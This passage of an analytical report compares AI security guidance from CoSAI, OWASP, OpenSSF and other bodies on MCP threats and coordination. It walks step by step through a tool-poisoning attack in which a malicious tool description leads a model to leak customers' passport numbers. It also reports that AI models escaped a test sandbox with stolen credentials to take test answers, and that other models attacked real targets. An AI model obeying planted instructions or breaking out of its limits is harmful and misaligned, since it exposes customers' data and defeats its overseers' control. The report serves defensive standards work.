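ATLAS codes begin with "AML", so an analyst who searches the catalogue for AT1070 will not find it. The guide's tables also sort techniques under eight tactics, including "Manipulation" and "Influence Operations", which are not among MITRE's sixteen. The workstream marked a few techniques, such as goal hijacking, as proposed extensions to ATLAS, so readers will assume that the unmarked ones are real ATLAS entries.

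The guide's codes are also inconsistent. In the tables of system designs, AT1040 means model inversion, which is recovering private training data from a model's answers. In a case study on ChatGPT, it means disguising a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. A team that sorted its incidents by this code would mix up two unrelated attacks that call for different responses.

Another case study covers the 2019 breach at Capital One, in which an attacker took the personal data of more than 106 million people from the bank's cloud storage. The guide labels its table of techniques "MITRE ATLAS", but the codes come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. ATT&CK suits this breach better because it did not involve an attack on an AI model. The table also gives the code for System Information Discovery as T1007, when it is T1082 in ATT&CK, and lists Multi-hop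 Proxy as T1188, which MITRE had already replaced with T1090.003.

The mistakes undermine the workstream's advice to share incidents, because a company that followed the guide would have to recode its report before MITRE or other ATLAS users could match it to existing entries. CoSAI's Risk Map group published correct codes for prompt injection and data poisoning nine days after the board approved the guide. The defenders workstream could copy those codes into its guide and ask MITRE to check the rest.

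## Overlapping guidance on AI agents and the effort to coordinate it (2026)

CoSAI and OpenSSF avoided duplicating each other's work on model signing because OpenSSF already had a working format and several people belonged to both groups. Neither was true of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and by early 2026 developers could choose from hundreds of MCP servers, the programs that give AI models outside tools and data, according to *MCP-38 Threat Taxonomy* (2026). CoSAI, two OWASP projects and an OpenSSF group each wrote their own catalogue of MCP security risks.

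### Four catalogues

CoSAI's board approved its MCP paper on 8 January 2026. CoSAI refers to "almost forty" threats in the abstract but lists only 34. It sorts them into twelve categories, mostly by the defence that is missing or has failed, such as access control or logging. It also divides them into three tiers. Seven threats come from MCP's design, eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, and nineteen are ordinary security problems. The tiers are probably the most useful part of the paper, because a company with sound ordinary security can start with the seven threats that come from MCP's design.

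OWASP has two Top 10 lists, one for AI agents in general and one for MCP. The GenAI Security Project published the first, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025, and OWASP (2025) built the entries around real incidents. It applies to agents whether or not they use MCP. TrustThink's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025), an index entry, lists security teams, AI engineers, architects and governance leaders as its audience. A separate OWASP project wrote the MCP list, which OWASP describes as a beta version open to feedback.

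OpenSSF's catalogue of MCP attacks, *SAF-MCP* (formerly SAFE-MCP), is the longest. It is modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK and sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. *SAF-MCP* gives a total of 85 techniques, although its table has 86.

| Catalogue | Entries | How the writers sorted them | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's MCP paper | 34 threats | Twelve categories of failure and three tiers | People who build, deploy or connect to MCP servers; later, MCP's maintainers |
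| OWASP's agent list | 10 risks | Leading risks | Security teams, engineers, architects, governance leaders |
| OWASP's MCP list (beta) | 10 risks | Leading risks | AI developers, machine learning engineers, security practitioners |
| OpenSSF's SAF-MCP | 85 techniques | Fourteen attacker goals | Security teams, developers, compliance officers, staff who test defences by attacking them |

The audience for all four includes developers who connect an assistant to an MCP server. Their different forms partly justify the overlap. A short list helps a team decide what to fix first, while a long catalogue with codes helps an analyst record exactly what an attacker did. CoSAI's paper devotes more of its length to defences.

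Even so, the writers could have coordinated more. SAF-MCP belongs to the OpenSSF's AI/ML Security Working Group, which also produced the signing format, and Jay White of Microsoft helps lead both that group and CoSAI's supply chain workstream. But a different CoSAI workstream wrote the MCP paper, and the paper's credits include none of SAF-MCP's leads or maintainers. CoSAI reported working with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers. It named MITRE ATLAS, the NIST AI RMF and MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, as existing frameworks, and argued that such frameworks assume components behave predictably. It mentioned neither SAFE-MCP nor OWASP's agent list, and the argument hardly applies to the OWASP list, which OWASP had written for autonomous systems.

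### One attack, four labels

Tool poisoning appears in all four catalogues. Suppose a travel company connects its booking assistant to an outside currency converter.

1. The assistant's software asks the converter's MCP server what tools it offers.
2. The server sends back each tool's name and a description in ordinary language.
3. The model reads the description to learn when and how to use the tool.
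4. An attacker who controls the server has added a line to the description, telling the model to put the customer's passport number in the notes field of every request.
5. The model may obey, because it has no reliable way to separate information from instructions. The employee sees only a correct exchange rate.

| Catalogue | Entry | Where it belongs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's MCP paper | Threat 2 | MCP-T4, failure to separate data from instructions | Altered tool descriptions, metadata or settings |
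| OWASP's MCP list | MCP03 | An entry of its own | Compromised tools, plugins or their outputs |
| OWASP's agent list | ASI04 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned components, including MCP ones |
| OpenSSF's SAF-MCP | SAF-T1001 | Initial access | Instructions hidden in tool descriptions |

The labels don't cover exactly the same attacks. If the attacker left the description alone and hid the instruction in the converter's answer, OWASP would still class the attack as MCP03, but CoSAI would class it as resource content poisoning, its threat 4. If the server offered an accurate description and changed it after the company had approved the tool, the attack would be a "rug pull" in SAF-MCP, under SAF-T1201. CoSAI puts rug pulls under threat 32, among the ordinary attacks on software updates. The SAF-MCP code has also changed since April, when OpenSSF (2026) presented the catalogue with the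 same attack listed as SAFE-T1201.

The groups agree much more on advice than on labels. CoSAI tells companies to keep a list of approved servers, check signatures before installing anything, and treat tool descriptions as untrusted input. SAF-MCP lists cryptographic checks on tool descriptions and verification against a registry among the first controls to implement. OWASP's February 2026 guide for people who build MCP servers also calls for cryptographic signing against tool poisoning, according to Cyber Compliance Watch. The approved list matters as much as the signature, because if the attacker wrote the converter's original description, its signature will be valid.

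The guidance differs somewhat on how far to rely on people. OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) emphasises human oversight. CoSAI suggests that cautious companies stop staff from turning off confirmation prompts, but warns that safety should not depend on users alone, because they tire of prompts and approve them without reading. SAF-MCP rates user warnings as only "Medium", which it defines as stopping 40 to 60 percent of the attacks a control targets. These ratings are less exact than they look, since the list gives no measurements to support them and includes "Behavioral Monitoring" and "Behavioural Monitoring" as separate controls, one rated High and the other Medium-High.

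A travel company would therefore take many of the same precautions whichever of these bodies it followed. The overlap causes more trouble when the company has to exchange information, for instance if its security supplier reports attacks by SAF-MCP code and its auditor asks for evidence by OWASP code. Even some of CoSAI's own sponsors use other bodies' labels. Microsoft, a Premier sponsor, organizes its advice for Azure users by OWASP code. Under *MCP03*, it calls for a registry of approved tools and a review whenever a tool's description changes.

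Other organisations kept publishing their own guidance. *MCP-38* defines 38 categories of its own and maps them to OWASP's lists. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which gives further advice on secure design. The Cloud Security Alliance has a seat on CoSAI's steering committee but also runs its own technical group, described in *MCP Security*. The AI Alliance, which also has a seat, took the better approach of summarising CoSAI's paper in its guide (Molloy and Wampler, 2025) instead of writing a competing one. This was again partly due to shared staff, since Ian Molloy of IBM co-leads the workstream that wrote CoSAI's paper.

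With so many catalogues, readers can lose track of who wrote which. SoftwareSeni's *SAFE-MCP*, a page on the software company's website, credits CoSAI with cataloguing "more than 80 attack techniques across 14 tactic categories", but those figures are OpenSSF's. CoSAI has announced a second version of its MCP guidance, which would be a good place to link its 34 threats to the OWASP and SAF-MCP codes.

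### MOSAIC and the case for light coordination

On 21 April 2026, several of the bodies responsible for this guidance met in Arlington, Virginia, and formed MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. The OWASP AI Exchange convened the meeting, with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as co-host. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* lists eight founding participants:

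- CoSAI
- the OWASP AI Exchange
- the OWASP GenAI Security Project
- NIST
- the Cloud Security Alliance
- the SANS Institute
- the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit known for its security checklists
- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group on machine learning security

The founders wanted to spare practitioners from reconciling conflicting advice. Rob Lee, the SANS Institute's head of research, said its students got different answers when they asked which AI security framework to follow. The SANS Institute's announcement, *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), also cites a survey in which 27 percent of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in staff skills. That doesn't show that conflicting guidance causes breaches, since a team can lack skills even when every framework agrees. The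 comparison of MCP advice suggests that inconsistent terms are a bigger problem than contradictory instructions.

The participants agreed to share their scope, roadmaps and planned publications on GitHub. They also planned common definitions of safety, security and risk, terms that cause confusion. CoSAI excludes "safety" from its scope, while TrustThink describes OWASP's agent list as covering both security and safety risks. If an agent deletes a customer's files by mistake, with no attacker involved, a company could reasonably conclude that OWASP covers the problem and CoSAI does not.

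The AI Exchange contributed a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that links terms and controls from different standards. The maintainers link each entry in a framework to a common requirement, where readers can find every other entry linked to it. If each of the eight participants had one framework, mapping every pair directly would take 28 tables, while OpenCRE would need only eight sets of links. When a framework changed, its maintainers would update one set of links instead of seven tables.

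A hub can also hide differences between frameworks. If OpenCRE linked both MCP03 and CoSAI's threat 2 to a requirement on tool poisoning, the link would not show that OWASP includes poisoned outputs and CoSAI does not. CoSAI's Risk Map has the same weakness, but in a hub, one loose match affects the mappings to every connected framework. Each framework's maintainers would have to check the links to their own documents, and MOSAIC is well placed to arrange this.

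The founders deliberately kept MOSAIC lightweight. Rob van der Veer, who led the meeting, said, "Our job here is not to build another framework." Participants remain fully independent, and the group is open to other mature initiatives. This design is practical because NIST, as a government agency, cannot let outside groups decide what it publishes, and CoSAI's representative could not have made a binding promise when only CoSAI's governing board can approve its papers. A stricter agreement would have taken much longer than an afternoon to reach and might have left out the bodies whose participation mattered most.

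But members don't have to act on what they learn. Any of them can read the others' roadmaps and still publish another list of MCP threats. MOSAIC has no procedure for deciding who handles which subject, and its members may not agree on its purpose. CIS expects the group to publish "clear, practical best practices" (*MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation*, 2026), which seems close to the extra framework that van der Veer ruled out.

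Sharing roadmaps could still help a great deal, because the groups writing about MCP could have avoided much of the duplication if they had known one another's plans early enough. A body that learns of a competing draft has its own reason to stop work, since its volunteers have limited time.

MOSAIC's first working product was the OpenCRE taxonomy, which the AI Exchange released in beta when the group formed. The common definitions were not yet written on 18 May, when CIS said that working groups would start immediately with terminology. OpenSSF, the body behind SAF-MCP, was not among the founding participants.

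### MITRE, the Frontier Model Forum and the government institutes

MITRE was not a founding participant, but it has more to offer the project than most of the founders because the others take much of their vocabulary from ATT&CK and ATLAS. SAF-MCP links its techniques to ATT&CK codes where possible, and CoSAI's Risk Map links to ATLAS. If MITRE changes a code, the participants' documents that use it go out of date.

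The Frontier Model Forum was also missing. In March 2025 it announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchange serves companies that build the most capable models, whereas CoSAI publishes for anyone who uses AI. A flaw that lets attackers bypass a model's safeguards might concern both bodies, because developers need to hear of it quickly and in confidence, and their customers need advice on what to change.

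CoSAI and the Forum share many backers. Five of the Forum's six members in May 2024 helped found CoSAI, and the sixth, Meta, became a Premier sponsor in February 2026. But only three of CoSAI's ten Premier sponsors that month (Google, Meta and Microsoft) belonged to the Forum. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) lists the others as EY, IBM, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, several of which sell security products or advice.

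CoSAI's charter named the Forum as a future partner, but CoSAI's review of its second year mentions no joint project with the Forum. It also doesn't mention any work with the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The review celebrates new ties with OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, so it would probably have included a project with a government institute if there had been one. CAISI is part of NIST, so NIST's place in MOSAIC gives CAISI a possible route to CoSAI, but MOSAIC doesn't list CAISI itself.

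The institutes and CoSAI mostly focus on different risks. The institutes test whether a model could, for example, break into a company's network if someone asked it to, while CoSAI advises companies on how to stop an attacker from taking over an assistant they have installed. A model that isn't capable of hacking could still leak customer records if it reads a tool description containing malicious instructions.

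Their work overlaps in CoSAI's defenders workstream, which CoSAI says aims to scale investment and defences as AI models make "pivotal offensive cybersecurity advancements". The workstream needs to know when such an advance has happened, and the institutes are among the few bodies that test for it. If they found that a new model could exploit a published flaw within minutes, the workstream could tell companies to shorten their deadlines for installing fixes. This division of labour would make sense even without a formal agreement.

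NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), a project announced in August 2025, has a similar name to CoSAI but is not a CoSAI workstream or a joint project. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's long-established security catalogue to a particular kind of system, such as a single AI agent.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026, it became much harder to separate testing models from securing deployed systems. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, during a test of their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to take the test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three models had attacked real targets during its own tests. On 25 August, CoSAI published a post urging companies to sandbox their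 agents and treat them like potential insider threats.

NVIDIA and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 companies at the launch, while SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) put the number at about two dozen. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all founding sponsors of CoSAI, had not joined by 4 August.

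The Open Secure AI Alliance is a Linux Foundation project, like OpenSSF, and builds on OpenSSF's work. Several of the alliance's backers, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Cisco, also sponsor CoSAI. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* sets out a plan to secure the whole system around an agent, including its identity, permissions and isolation from other systems. CoSAI's agent workstream covers many of the same topics.

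The alliance puts more weight than CoSAI on shared code and open models, so their work could be complementary. In its MCP paper, CoSAI recommends Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, which Amazon has contributed to the alliance. CoSAI can explain when a company needs such rules, and the alliance can help maintain software that enforces them. CoSAI and OpenSSF divided their work on model signing in much the same way. This division would be harder to maintain if the alliance also began to write general guidance, and its first proposal moves somewhat in that direction.

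That proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is unconnected to SAFE-MCP despite the similar name. Alliance members invited public comments on it on 4 August in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would warn anyone affected, look for recurring failures and recommend defences based on the evidence. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the exchange might also publish tests, detection rules and incident response guidance.

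CoSAI already has an incident response framework, which tells companies to submit what they learn to MITRE. A company whose agent went wrong could therefore face two requests for the same report, or three if it belongs to the Forum. SAFE still adds something to ordinary vulnerability reporting. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that such reporting suits agents poorly, because there may be no flaw to patch when an agent uses access it should never have had. Krell expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable, since companies rarely publish them.

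The missing developers are a serious weakness in this plan. Hugging Face, which was breached in July, helped draft SAFE, but OpenAI, whose models carried out the breach, had not joined the alliance. Hugging Face can report what happened on its servers, but only OpenAI can explain what its models were doing before reaching them. CoSAI has both OpenAI and several of SAFE's drafters among its backers, so it could at least help them agree on one format for incident reports.
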